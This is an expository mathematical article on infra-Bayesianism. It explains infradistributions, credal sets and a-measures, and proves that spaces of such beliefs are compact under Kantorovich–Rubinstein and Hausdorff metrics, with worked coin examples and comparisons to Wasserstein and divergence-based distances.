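# Metrics, topologies and compactness for spaces of infradistributions

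## What an infradistribution is and why it needs a notion of distance

An infradistribution represents an uncertain belief with a set of probability distributions, or of somewhat more general objects, whereas ordinary probability theory uses a single distribution. The value of a bet is its lowest expected payoff across the set. Infradistributions are the central objects of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy set out in forum posts starting in August 2020.

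The theory starts from a weakness in Bayesian learning, which Diffractor and Vanessa describe in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses, and many of the guarantees about its behaviour assume that one of these hypotheses describes the world exactly. If the world is too complex for the learner to compute, none of them does. A set of distributions can still be right about part of the world. For example, if every other bit in an endless sequence is 0, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is the set of all distributions with that property. This hypothesis leaves the remaining bits open, so a learner can discover the pattern without modelling the rest.

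But a learner with many such hypotheses has to weigh them against each other, approximate some by others and follow them to a limit as evidence comes in. All of this requires a definition of when two beliefs are close.

### A coin with an uncertain bias

Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of heads, p, lies somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and we have no grounds for treating one value in that range as likelier than another. This is usually called Knightian uncertainty. A ticket that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected payoff of p, which is 0.3 at worst. A ticket that pays 1 on tails has an expected payoff of 1 − p, which is 0.4 at worst, when p = 0.6.

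The two values add up to 0.7, yet someone who holds both tickets receives 1 for certain. No single distribution could produce this gap, because expectations under one distribution always add. The gap arises because the value of p that minimizes one ticket's expected payoff raises the other's. Worst-case values are therefore concave in the bet rather than linear, meaning that a blend of two bets is worth at least the same blend of their separate values.

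The range from 0.3 to 0.6 is a simple credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the term "credal set" to Levi and notes that Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. Convex means that the set contains every average of its members, and closed means that it contains its limits, so the endpoints 0.3 and 0.6 belong to it. Adding these averages and limits to a set does not change its worst-case expectation. An average of two expectations is never below the lower of the two, and adding an endpoint only ensures that some member reaches the lowest value that the others approach.

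### What the scale and the constant are for

When a learner observes an event, updating each distribution in a credal set separately loses information. The ordinary procedure removes the outcomes that did not happen and rescales each distribution to a total of 1. If the event had probability 0.9 under one distribution and 0.1 under another, this erases the fact that the first gave it nine times the probability. The theory therefore keeps the truncated distributions at their reduced totals, 0.9 and 0.1, and rescales the whole set together at the end. The members of the set are then measures, which, unlike probability distributions, can have any finite nonnegative total mass.

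Each measure m also comes with a constant b, the expected value that the agent's plan gets from outcomes that an observation has ruled out. Without b, the choice that looks best after the observation can contradict the plan that looked best before it.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment named COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between the two environments. After tails it should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so it only has to decide what to say after heads. If it plans to say "tails" there too, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If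 it plans to say "heads", it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It should plan to say "tails", because its worst-case expectation is then 0.5 rather than 0.25.

Suppose the coin lands heads, which has probability one half in both environments. Either word now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that considered only future reward would be indifferent between them. The constants b break the tie. COPY has b = 0.5, because the agent would have earned 1 in the half of cases where the coin fell tails, and REVERSE HEADS has b = 0.25. The remaining mass is one half in each environment, so a reward of 1 adds 0.5. "Heads" is worth the lower of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.25 + 0, and "tails" the lower of 0.5 + 0 and 0.25 + 0.5. Their values are therefore 0.25 and 0.5, the same as before the toss.

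An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a nonnegative measure and b is a nonnegative constant. It gives a payoff function f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies the offset b as what separates the infra-Bayesian approach from a direct application of credal sets.

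The last step is rescaling. After the toss of heads, a payoff of 0 everywhere has a worst-case value of 0.25, and a payoff of 1 everywhere has a worst-case value of 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 maps these values to 0 and 1. Both measures then have a total mass of 1 again, and the constants become 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. COPY keeps its advantage, which lets the agent continue to follow its original plan.

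### The set form and the functional form

In its set form, an infradistribution is a set H of a-measures that is closed, convex, upper-complete and normalised. (The earliest version used a slightly wider class of pairs.) Upper-complete means that H contains every point that could be added without lowering the worst-case value of any bet. For example, if (m, b) belongs to H, so does (m, b + 0.1). This condition serves one of Diffractor and Vanessa's stated aims for the theory, that two distinct hypotheses should differ in something that matters. Many different sets can give identical values for each bet, and the upper-complete one can represent them all. Normalised means that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1.

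The functional form drops the set and keeps only the values. It is a rule h that assigns a number to each payoff function f, and it comes from H by

h(f) = the lowest value of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H,

or, if no member reaches a lowest value, the greatest lower bound. Such a rule is monotone (a bet that pays at least as much everywhere is worth at least as much), concave, and normalised as before. It also has to satisfy a continuity condition, whose exact wording has changed from one version of the theory to the next. For the coin, h gives a bet that pays x on heads and y on tails the value 0.3x + 0.7y if x is the larger payoff, and 0.6x + 0.4y if y is.

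We can recover H from h by collecting every a-measure (m, b) for which m(f) + b is at least h(f) for every f. For the coin, the two tickets are enough to determine which probability distributions with b = 0 are in H. Such a distribution must give the heads ticket an expected value of at least 0.3 and the tails ticket at least 0.4, which holds exactly when p is between 0.3 and 0.6, inclusive.

The two forms are meant to correspond one to one, so that any theorem about one translates into a theorem about the other. This correspondence depends on the continuity condition, and Appel's December 2020 proof contained an error on this point.

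### Distance, limits and compactness

A metric assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point never makes it shorter. On the real line, |x − y| is a metric. For beliefs about a coin, the distance could be the larger of the gaps between corresponding endpoints, so the range from 0.3 to 0.6 is 0.02 away from the range from 0.31 to 0.62. A topology is a looser structure that determines which sets are open, and therefore which sequences converge and to what, without assigning distances. Quite different metrics can have the same topology.

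A function between metric spaces is continuous if, whenever points converge, its values converge to its value at the limit. On the interval from 0 to 1, a payoff of x is continuous, but a payoff that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else is not, because the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach 0 while the payoff stays at 1. A stronger property is being Lipschitz with constant L, which means that the function's value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. For example, 3x is Lipschitz with constant 3. The square root of x is continuous on the same interval but has no such constant, because its slope grows without bound as x approaches 0.

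A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the space. The real numbers are complete, but the fractions are not, since the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on converges to the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. A metric space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints is compact, but the natural numbers are not, because the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on has no convergent subsequence. A set is precompact if it lies inside a compact set. The interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints is precompact in the real line, though it is not compact.

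Most of the later theory is about Polish spaces. A space is Polish if some complete metric gives its topology and some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line is Polish, with the fractions as the countable set, and so are the natural numbers. The open interval from 0 to 1 is incomplete under the usual distance, but it is still Polish because it can be stretched onto the whole real line without changing which sequences converge in it. The space of all bounded sequences of numbers, where the distance between two sequences is the largest gap between corresponding terms, is not Polish. It contains uncountably many sequences made only of 0s and 1s, all at distance 1 from each other, so no countable set can come arbitrarily close to all of them.

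The standard notion of a limit for probability distributions is weak convergence. Distributions μ₁, μ₂, … converge weakly to μ if the expectation of every bounded continuous function under μₙ approaches its expectation under μ. Weak convergence of measures is defined the same way. For example, if μₙ puts all its probability on the point 1/n, then these distributions converge weakly to the one that puts everything on 0, although each μₙ gives 0 no probability. On the natural numbers, the distributions that put everything on n have no weak limit, because the probability moves off to infinity. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) already uses weak convergence in its definition of a credal set, where "closed" means closed in the weak topology.

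### Four demands on a space of beliefs

A useful metric on beliefs has to let enough sequences converge and still control expected values. The metric that puts every two distinct beliefs at distance 1 does the second but not the first, so it is useless. The space is complete under this metric, and expected values never jump under a small change of belief, because no two distinct beliefs are close. But a learner whose range for the coin narrows step by step towards 0.3 to 0.6 stays at distance 1 from that range, and only finite sets of beliefs are compact. Four conditions make precise what a good metric needs: a mixture of hypotheses is again a hypothesis, limits stay in the space, an optimal policy exists, and expected values change little when the belief changes little.

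Mixtures matter because a prior over hypotheses is a mixture of them. A learner that gives weight one half to the range from 0.3 to 0.6 for the probability of heads, and one half to the range from 0.7 to 0.9, values each bet at the average of its two worst cases. The heads ticket is worth 0.5 and the tails ticket 0.25, so the mixture is itself a belief of the same kind, the range from 0.5 to 0.75. With infinitely many hypotheses, a mixture may not give every bet a finite value. For example, suppose hypothesis number i values a bet at 4ⁱ times its payoff on heads, or at 1 if that is lower. Each of these rules is monotone, concave and normalised, but if they have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the mixture values a bet that loses 1 on heads at −2 − 4 − 8 − …, which diverges. This happens because the total mass of the measures grows without limit along the list, and a cap on that mass prevents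 it.

The space of infradistributions should be complete, meaning that a sequence of ever better approximations should converge to an infradistribution, so that the same rules for deciding and updating apply to the limit. For a coin, the space of ranges of chances is complete if the ranges may include 0 and 1. It is not complete if every chance must lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the chances 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on converge to 0, which is excluded.

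Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the agent's options as much as on its beliefs. Suppose a button gives a reward of 1 − 1/n if the agent presses it on day n, and 0 if the agent never presses it. Waiting another day is always better than pressing now, so no policy is optimal. As n grows, the policy of pressing on day n converges to never pressing, but its value approaches 1, while never pressing has value 0. The standard way to exclude such cases is to show that the space of policies is compact and that value depends continuously on the policy, because a continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum.

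The proof section to *An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* shows that the set of distributions over histories depends continuously on the policy when the environments have discounted futures. If a sequence of policies converges, then for any horizon T the policies eventually agree with the limit policy up to time T. Two histories that are identical up to T lie within γᵀ of each other, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so the values of a payoff function with Lipschitz constant 1 differ by at most γᵀ on them. As T grows, the difference in expected payoff vanishes. The distribution over histories therefore converges weakly in each environment, and the set of these distributions converges as a whole.

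No useful metric can guarantee that nearby beliefs give similar expected values for all bets at once. If the endpoints of the coin's range move by 0.01, the value of a bet with a stake of 1 changes by at most 0.01, but the value of a bet with a stake of 1,000 can change by 10. Steep payoffs cause a similar problem when outcomes are numbers. Certainty that the outcome is 0 is close to certainty that it is 0.01, but a payoff that rises from 0 to 1 between those two points is worth 0 under the first belief and 1 under the second. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) metric, the usual way to quantify weak convergence, therefore compares expectations only over functions of limited size and steepness.

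### Three settings in two years

Credal sets go back to Levi's work of 1980 and Walley's of 1991. Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models", which Appel set out to condense into one short piece. Five months later the two had a new theory. By their own account, almost all of the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, and Appel wrote everything up and fleshed out the proofs. The forum's index page *Infra-Bayesianism* dates Appel's *Basic Inframeasure Theory* to 27 August 2020 and its sequel, *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, to 16 December 2020. The sequel dropped the requirement that the outcome space be compact, which had excluded the natural numbers and the real line, and extended expectations to functions with values outside the range from 0 to 1. *Infra-Topology*, which Appel posted on 22 April 2022, corrected the December post by replacing its whole topological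 part. Appel posted it separately because it had grown too long for a collection of other results posted just before it.

| Post | Outcome space | Functions that have an expectation | Points of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, August 2020 | compact metric space | continuous, with values from 0 to 1 | sa-measures: pairs (m, b) in which m may be negative in places, as long as b is at least the total of the negative part |
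| *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, December 2020 | Polish space | all bounded continuous functions | a-measures |
| *Infra-Topology*, April 2022 | Polish space | all bounded continuous functions, with a new continuity condition on h | a-measures of total mass at most 1 |

Later expositions tend to return to the simplest case. The 2020 introduction now has a note referring newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses only credal sets to keep the mathematics simple.

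## Sets of probability distributions on a compact space

A credal set used as a belief is called a crisp infradistribution. Crisp infradistributions on a compact outcome space are the best-behaved beliefs in the theory. Under a suitable metric, the space of these beliefs is compact, and worst-case expectations change continuously with the belief. The outcome space X could be the two faces of a coin, the interval from 0 to 1, or the set of all infinite bit sequences, where two sequences are closer the later they first differ. To build the metric, we define a distance between two distributions and then use it to define a distance between two sets of distributions.

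### From two distributions to two sets

The KR metric compares two distributions μ and ν through the payoff whose expected value differs most between them:

d(μ, ν) = the largest value of |μ(f) − ν(f)| over all 1-Lipschitz functions f on X with values from −1 to 1.

Suppose μ puts all its probability on a point x and ν puts all its probability on a point y. The expected values of f then differ by |f(x) − f(y)|, which is at most the distance d(x, y) because f is 1-Lipschitz, and at most 2 because its values lie between −1 and 1. The payoff f(z) = min(d(z, y), 2) − 1 attains the smaller of these bounds, so the KR distance between the two point masses is min(d(x, y), 2). For example, the point masses at 0 and 0.01 are 0.01 apart.

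For coins, let heads and tails be at distance 1. If two coins have chances of heads p and q, the expected values of f differ by (p − q) times f(heads) − f(tails). The second factor lies between −1 and 1, so the KR distance is |p − q|.

A simpler choice would be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It agrees with the KR metric on coins but not on the interval from 0 to 1. The point masses at 0 and 1/n are at total variation distance 1 for every n, because the event "the outcome is exactly 0" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The same is true of any two distinct point masses on the interval, so a sequence of distinct point masses has no convergent subsequence, and the space of distributions is not compact under this metric. The KR distance between the point masses at 0 and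 1/n is 1/n, and on a compact space KR convergence is equivalent to weak convergence.

The Hausdorff distance extends this to sets. The distance between two closed sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For the coin ranges [0.3, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.9], the point of the first range farthest from the second is 0.3, which is 0.1 away from 0.4. The point of the second farthest from the first is 0.9, which is 0.3 away from 0.6. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 0.3.

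We have to measure in both directions. The range [0.4, 0.5] lies inside [0.3, 0.6], so each of its points is at distance 0 from the larger range, although the two beliefs differ. Measuring from the larger range gives 0.1. The sets also have to be closed, because the range from 0.3 to 0.6 without its endpoints is at distance 0 from the range with them.

### The same distance from expected values

Comparing the beliefs in their functional form gives the same number. Suppose a bet pays s more on heads than on tails, where s is between −1 and 1. If s is positive, the worst case is the lowest chance of heads, which is 0.3 in one range and 0.4 in the other, so the worst-case values differ by 0.1 times s. If s is negative, the worst case is the highest chance of heads, 0.6 or 0.9, and the values differ by 0.3 times the size of s. The ticket that pays 1 on tails reaches the largest possible difference,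 0.3, because its worst-case value is 0.4 under the first belief and 0.1 under the second.

Let A and B be any credal sets on a compact space, and let h_A(f) and h_B(f) be the lowest expected values of a payoff f over the members of A and B. The Hausdorff distance between A and B equals the largest value of |h_A(f) − h_B(f)| over the payoffs f that the KR metric allows.

The difference in values is never larger than the Hausdorff distance r. For any payoff f, let μ be the member of A with the lowest expected value of f. Some ν in B is within r of μ, so ν(f) is at most μ(f) + r, and h_B(f) is therefore at most h_A(f) + r. The same reasoning works with A and B exchanged.

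We also need a payoff for which the difference is as large as r. Suppose that some μ in A is at least r away from every member of B. For each ν in B, there is a payoff whose expected value is at least r higher under ν than under μ, but this payoff may depend on ν, and we need a single one that works for all of B. A minimax theorem shows that one exists. Consider a game where one player picks ν from B to make ν(f) − μ(f) small, and the other picks f to make it large. Both choose from compact convex sets, and the quantity is linear in each choice, so the second player loses nothing by choosing first. Hence some f satisfies ν(f) ≥ μ(f) + r for every ν in B, so h_B(f) ≥ μ(f) + r ≥ h_A(f) + r.

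The argument needs convex sets. Suppose one set contains only two distributions for a coin, certain heads and certain tails, and another contains every distribution, with the probability of heads ranging from 0 to 1. Every bet has the same worst-case value under both sets. But the Hausdorff distance between them is 0.5, because the fair-coin distribution is 0.5 away from both certain heads and certain tails.

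Li and Lin (2015), in *Generalized Wasserstein distance and weak convergence of sublinear expectations*, proved the identity for the Wasserstein distance of order 1 by the same minimax argument. This distance allows every 1-Lipschitz payoff, without a limit on its values, so two point masses 5 apart are at Wasserstein distance 5 but KR distance 2. Li and Lin used the highest expected value over a set instead of the lowest, but the two versions are equivalent because the highest expected value of f is minus the lowest expected value of −f.

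On a compact space, the KR and Wasserstein distances have the same convergent sequences. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, a 1-Lipschitz payoff varies by at most D. Subtracting a suitable constant and dividing by max(1, D/2) makes the payoff satisfy the KR limits, so the Wasserstein distance is at most max(1, D/2) times the KR distance.

The identity also bounds the error in valuing any bet. A bet whose payoff has Lipschitz constant 3 and values from −2 to 2 satisfies the KR limits after division by 3. So if two beliefs are 0.01 apart, their worst-case values for this bet differ by at most 0.03.

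### Compactness in three steps

The proof starts with single distributions. A set of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set of outcomes has probability greater than 1 − ε under every distribution in the set. *Sets of Probability Measures and Convex Combination Spaces* (Alonso de la Fuente and Terán, 2023) states Prokhorov's theorem that, on a complete separable metric space, a set of distributions is tight if and only if its closure under weak convergence is compact. If X is compact, the set of all distributions on X is tight, because X itself has probability 1 under each of them. This set is also closed, so it is compact. The set of all distributions on the natural numbers is neither tight nor compact, because every compact set of natural numbers is finite, and some distribution puts probability 1 on a number outside it.

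For a compact X, we can also find the limit directly. Given any sequence of distributions, we choose a countable list of payoffs that comes uniformly close to every continuous payoff. The expected values of the first payoff are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence. The expected values of the second payoff converge along a further subsequence, and so on down the list. If we take the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second and so on, the expected values converge for every payoff on the list, and therefore for every continuous payoff. The limits define a linear, monotone rule that gives the constant payoff 1 the value 1. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such rule on a compact space is the expectation under some distribution.

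The second step, from points to sets, uses the fact that the nonempty closed subsets of any compact metric space M form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance. A complete metric space is compact if, for every positive radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. *An application of approach theory to the relative Hausdorff measure of non-compactness* (Berckmoes, Hellemans and colleagues, 2016) uses a numerical version of this condition. It takes the greatest lower bound of the radii for which finitely many balls are enough, which must be 0 for the space to be compact.

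To cover the space of closed subsets of M, we choose finitely many points such that every point of M is within ε of one of them. For any closed set A, the chosen points within ε of A form a set at Hausdorff distance at most ε from A. Only finitely many sets can arise this way, because a finite list of points has finitely many subsets. For the coin, every chance is within 0.05 of one of the eleven chances 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. These have 2,047 nonempty subsets, so 2,047 balls of radius 0.05 cover all the closed sets of chances. To cover only the ranges, 66 balls are enough, one for each pair of endpoints (possibly equal) among the eleven chances. For example, the range from 0.34 to 0.58 is 0.04 away from the range from 0.3 to 0.6.

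It remains to show that limits exist. Let A₁, A₂, … be closed sets that eventually get arbitrarily close to one another, and let A be the set of all limits of convergent sequences that take one point from each Aₙ. Pick a subsequence in which the distance from each set to the next is below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From any point of one set in this subsequence, we can move to a nearby point of the next set and continue in this way. The steps have a finite total length, so the points converge to a point of A. This total is small if we start far along the subsequence, so every point of a late set is close to A. Conversely, each point of A is close to all sufficiently late sets, and since late sets are close to one another, how late a set must be does not depend on the point. The sets Aₙ therefore converge to A, which is nonempty and closed.

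Finally, the limit has to be convex. Let credal sets Aₙ converge to A, and let μ and ν be members of A. Then some members μₙ and νₙ of Aₙ converge to μ and ν. Each Aₙ is convex, so it contains the average of μₙ and νₙ, and these averages converge to the average of μ and ν. That average is therefore at distance 0 from A, so it belongs to A because A is closed. The same reasoning applies to unequal weights. Credal sets thus form a closed subset of a compact space, so the space of credal sets is compact.

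Compactness implies completeness, because every Cauchy sequence has a convergent subsequence, and the whole sequence then converges to the same limit.

Compactness also implies that a sequence of credal sets converges to A if the worst-case value of every continuous payoff converges to its value under A. If the sequence did not converge to A, some subsequence would stay at least a fixed distance away from A, and by compactness a further subsequence would converge to a different credal set B. But every continuous payoff would have the same worst-case value under B as under A, and two credal sets with the same values are at distance 0.

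### Convergence without a choice of metric

The KR metric depends on the metric we choose for the outcomes. On the interval from 0 to 1, we could measure the distance between x and y as |x − y| or as |√x − √y|. The points 0 and 0.01 are 0.01 apart under the first metric and 0.1 apart under the second. Switching between these two metrics changes the distances between beliefs, but the same sequences of beliefs converge.

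The Vietoris topology explains why. It is defined on the nonempty compact subsets of a space using only the open sets of that space. For any finite collection of these open sets, the compact sets that lie inside their union and share at least one point with each of them form a basic open set. All other open sets in the Vietoris topology are unions of basic ones.

For example, the intervals (0.25, 0.35), (0.25, 0.65) and (0.55, 0.65) are open sets of chances of heads. A closed interval lies inside their union and meets all three exactly when its lower endpoint is in the first and its upper endpoint is in the third. These are the closed intervals at Hausdorff distance less than 0.05 from [0.3, 0.6].

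For compact sets, the Vietoris topology has the same convergent sequences as the Hausdorff distance. If a compact set C lies inside an open set, there is a positive gap between C and the complement of the open set, so any compact set close enough to C in Hausdorff distance also lies inside. Similarly, if C meets an open set, so does any compact set close enough to C. Conversely, we can cover C with finitely many small open balls centred in C. Any compact set that lies inside the union of these balls and meets each one is close to C in Hausdorff distance.

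For closed sets that are not compact, the gap can be zero. In the plane, the horizontal axis lies inside the region where |y| < 1/(1 + |x|). The height of this region tends to zero as |x| grows, so raising the axis by any positive amount moves part of it outside the region.

If two metrics on the outcomes have the same convergent sequences, the same payoffs are continuous under both. Weak convergence depends only on those payoffs, so both metrics give the same topology on distributions and the same Vietoris topology on compact sets of distributions. The choice of metric can still affect numerical error bounds and rates of convergence.

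### Mixing and intersecting hypotheses

A mixture of two credal sets with weights p and 1 − p consists of all the distributions pμ + (1 − p)ν with μ from the first set and ν from the second. The worst-case value of a payoff under the mixture is the weighted average of its worst-case values under the two sets, so if one set changes by 0.02 and the other by 0.04, an equal mixture changes by at most 0.03. Moving a weight of 0.01 from one set to the other changes the worst-case value of an allowed payoff by at most 0.02, because its values under the two sets lie between −1 and 1. A prior over infinitely many credal sets also defines a mixture, because every distribution in them has total mass 1.

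Joining two hypotheses with "or" is also continuous. The result is the smallest credal set that contains both, and its worst-case value for each bet is the lower of the two original values. If each original value changes by at most r, so does the lower one.

Joining two hypotheses with "and" means intersecting their sets, and intersection is not continuous. One reason is that the intersection may be empty. The coin ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.5 + 1/n to 0.7 are disjoint for every n, but their limits share the chance 0.5. When two coin ranges overlap, their intersection runs from the larger of their lower endpoints to the smaller of their upper endpoints, and it changes continuously with the ranges.

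With three outcomes, intersections can jump without ever being empty. Suppose we draw a ball that may be red, green or blue, with any two colours at distance 1. Under the first hypothesis, blue has chance 1/3 and red has any chance within 0.1 of 1/3. Under the second, red has the same range, but blue's chance is 1/3 plus 1/n times the amount by which red's chance exceeds 1/3. Green takes up the rest in both cases. On a diagram of all the distributions over three colours, the two hypotheses are line segments that cross at a small angle, at the single point where all three colours have chance 1/3.

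As n grows, the angle shrinks and the second segment converges to the first, with the distance between them at most 0.1/n. For every n the segments intersect only at that single point, but in the limit they coincide, so their intersection is the whole segment, whose ends are 0.1 away from the point. Someone who accepts both hypotheses values a ticket that pays 1 on red at 1/3 for every n, but at about 0.23 in the limit.

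A jump can only go in this direction. If distributions μₙ belong to both of two converging sequences of sets, any limit of the μₙ belongs to both limit sets. The intersection of the limits therefore contains the limit of the intersections and may be larger, so worst-case values can fall but not rise. With finitely many outcomes, no jump occurs if the two limit sets share a distribution that gives every outcome positive probability and one of the sets contains every distribution within some small distance of that distribution.

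### Wasserstein and entropy distances between sets

Li and Lin studied sets of distributions because of their use in financial models under Knightian uncertainty. Their result covers weakly compact convex sets of distributions on a Polish space that need not be compact. For a fixed point x₀, they require the highest expected value of d(x, x₀)·1{d(x, x₀) > K} over each set to tend to 0 as K grows. A sequence of such sets converges to another such set in the Wasserstein distance exactly when the highest expected value of every bounded continuous payoff converges to its value for the limit set and the tail condition holds uniformly along the sequence.

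On an unbounded space, the second requirement matters even for single distributions. Suppose μₙ gives probability 1/n to the outcome n and probability 1 − 1/n to the outcome 0. Then μₙ converges weakly to the point mass at 0, and its KR distance from that point mass is at most 2/n. But its Wasserstein distance from the point mass is always 1, because probability 1/n has to move a distance of n. On a compact space, distances are bounded, so the requirement holds automatically.

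For distributions on the real line, Alonso de la Fuente and Terán showed that Li and Lin's sets, if convexity is not required, are exactly the compact sets of distributions with finite mean. This let them derive properties of the space of sets from those of the space of single distributions. The space of sets is complete and separable under the Wasserstein distance because the space of single distributions is.

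They also proved a law of large numbers. Suppose the tosses of a coin are independent, but the chance of heads may vary from toss to toss between 0.3 and 0.6. After many tosses, the share of heads is very likely to be close to some number in that range, uniformly over all the ways the chance can vary. The share need not settle on one number. If the chance is 0.3 for one toss, 0.6 for the next 10, 0.3 for the next 100 and so on, the expected share of heads keeps swinging between about 0.33 and 0.57. The law is about averages of the outcomes of independent draws, whereas a mixture of hypotheses averages their probabilities. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, an equal mixture of two fair coins is still a fair coin, with outcomes 0 and 1, but the average of two independent tosses can also be 1/2.

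*Generalized Divergence Measures and Weak Convergence for the Sets of Probability Measures* (Li and Yu, 2025) replaces the distance between single distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities under μ and ν. The divergence from A to B is found by computing the smallest KL divergence from each member of A to a member of B, then taking the largest of these values. For credal sets, it is 0 exactly when A lies inside B, so it is 0 in both directions only when the sets are equal. The divergence from the coin range [0.3, 0.6] to [0.4, 0.9] is about 0.02, and in the opposite direction it is about 0.23.

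Li and Yu proved that if both divergences go to 0, so does the Hausdorff distance based on total variation. This convergence is stricter than convergence in the KR metric. For example, the point mass at 1/n converges to the point mass at 0 in the KR metric but not in total variation. Such a divergence can show whether one hypothesis is a special case of another, but it does not make the space of credal sets compact.

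### Measures with total mass at most 1

The compactness proof also works for measures with total mass less than 1. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a later post on the theory, uses only compact Polish spaces and sets of measures with total mass at most 1. We can apply the proof to these sets by adding one extra outcome to X, separate from all the others, and assigning the missing mass to it. A measure with total mass 0.7 becomes a probability distribution that gives the extra outcome probability 0.3. The enlarged space is still compact, so the closed convex sets of these measures also form a compact space.

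The KR metric's limit on the size of payoffs is essential when measures have different masses. For example, the constant payoffs 1, 10 and 100 are all 1-Lipschitz, and their expected values fall by 0.5, 5 and 50 when a probability distribution is scaled down to a mass of 0.5. The distance between the original and scaled distributions is 0.5 if payoffs must lie between −1 and 1, but it would be infinite if payoffs could be arbitrarily large.

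The cap on mass is just as necessary, because for any probability distribution μ, the measures μ, 2μ, 3μ and so on have no convergent subsequence. The pairs (μ, 1), (μ, 2), (μ, 3) and so on, which upper completion adds to any set that contains (μ, 0), also have no convergent subsequence.

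## Signed measures with an added constant

The August 2020 version of the theory uses a compact outcome space X. It allows measures to be negative in places but restricts payoffs to values from 0 to 1. Diffractor and Vanessa now describe the notation of their 2020 sequence as obsolete, but they say the sequence contains some results that appear nowhere else.

Signed measures let us treat the step from one a-measure to another as an addition, even when the step removes mass. A fair coin has mass 0.5 on heads, mass 0.5 on tails and b = 0. Suppose we remove mass 0.2 from heads and raise b to 0.2. A bet that pays x on heads and y on tails was worth 0.5x + 0.5y and is now worth 0.3x + 0.5y + 0.2. The difference is 0.2(1 − x), which is never negative because x is at most 1. We can therefore add the second a-measure to any set that contains the first without lowering any worst-case value. The step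 between them is not itself an a-measure, because it puts mass −0.2 on heads.

### When the constant covers the negative mass

Every finite signed measure m is the difference of two nonnegative measures that sit on disjoint parts of X. Let p be the total mass of the positive part and q the total mass of the negative part, both counted as nonnegative numbers. The pair (m, b) is an sa-measure if

q ≤ b.

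For example, a measure with mass 0.9 on heads and −0.2 on tails needs a constant b of at least 0.2. If b were 0.1, a ticket that pays 1 on tails would be worth −0.1.

The inequality holds exactly when m(f) + b is nonnegative for every continuous payoff f with values from 0 to 1. It is sufficient because the positive part of m contributes at least 0 to m(f) and the negative part at least −q, so m(f) + b is at least b − q.

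For the other direction, we need payoffs f for which m(f) comes arbitrarily close to −q. The function that is 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere would give −q, but it is usually discontinuous, so we approximate it. Given ε > 0, we can choose a compact set K inside the negative region that holds all but at most ε of the negative mass. K has no positive mass, so some open set around it has positive mass below ε. Let f be a continuous function that is 1 on K, 0 outside the open set and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. Then m(f) < ε − (q − ε) = −q + 2ε. If m(f) + b is never negative, then b > q − 2ε for every ε > 0, so b is at least q.

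It follows that the set of all sa-measures is closed. Suppose sa-measures (mₙ, bₙ) converge to (m, b), so mₙ converges weakly to m and bₙ converges to b. For each payoff f, the numbers mₙ(f) + bₙ are nonnegative and converge to m(f) + b, so m(f) + b is nonnegative. We cannot prove this by taking the limit of q, because positive and negative mass can cancel in the limit. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the point mass at 1/n minus the point mass at 0 has q = 1 for every n, but these measures converge weakly to the zero measure, which has q = 0.

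### Two bounds that give compactness

For any fixed numbers P and B, the sa-measures with p ≤ P and b ≤ B form a compact set. No separate bound on the negative mass q is necessary, because q is at most b.

To prove this, we take any sequence (mₙ, bₙ) in the set and write mₙ = pₙμₙ − qₙνₙ, where μₙ and νₙ are probability distributions. The numbers pₙ, qₙ and bₙ are bounded, and the probability distributions on a compact space form a compact space. We can therefore pass to a subsequence five times so that pₙ, qₙ, bₙ, μₙ and νₙ converge to p, q, b, μ and ν. The pairs then converge to (pμ − qν, b). Overlap between μ and ν can only cancel mass, so the limit has positive mass at most P, and its constant is at most B. The limit is an sa-measure because the set of sa-measures is closed.

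Compactness requires both bounds. If b is unbounded on a set, some sequence in the set has constants that grow to infinity, so none of its subsequences converges. If b stays below B but p is unbounded, the integral of the constant function 1 is m(1) = p − q ≥ p − B, which grows to infinity along some sequence in the set. No subsequence of that sequence converges weakly, because m(1) would then converge to a finite number.

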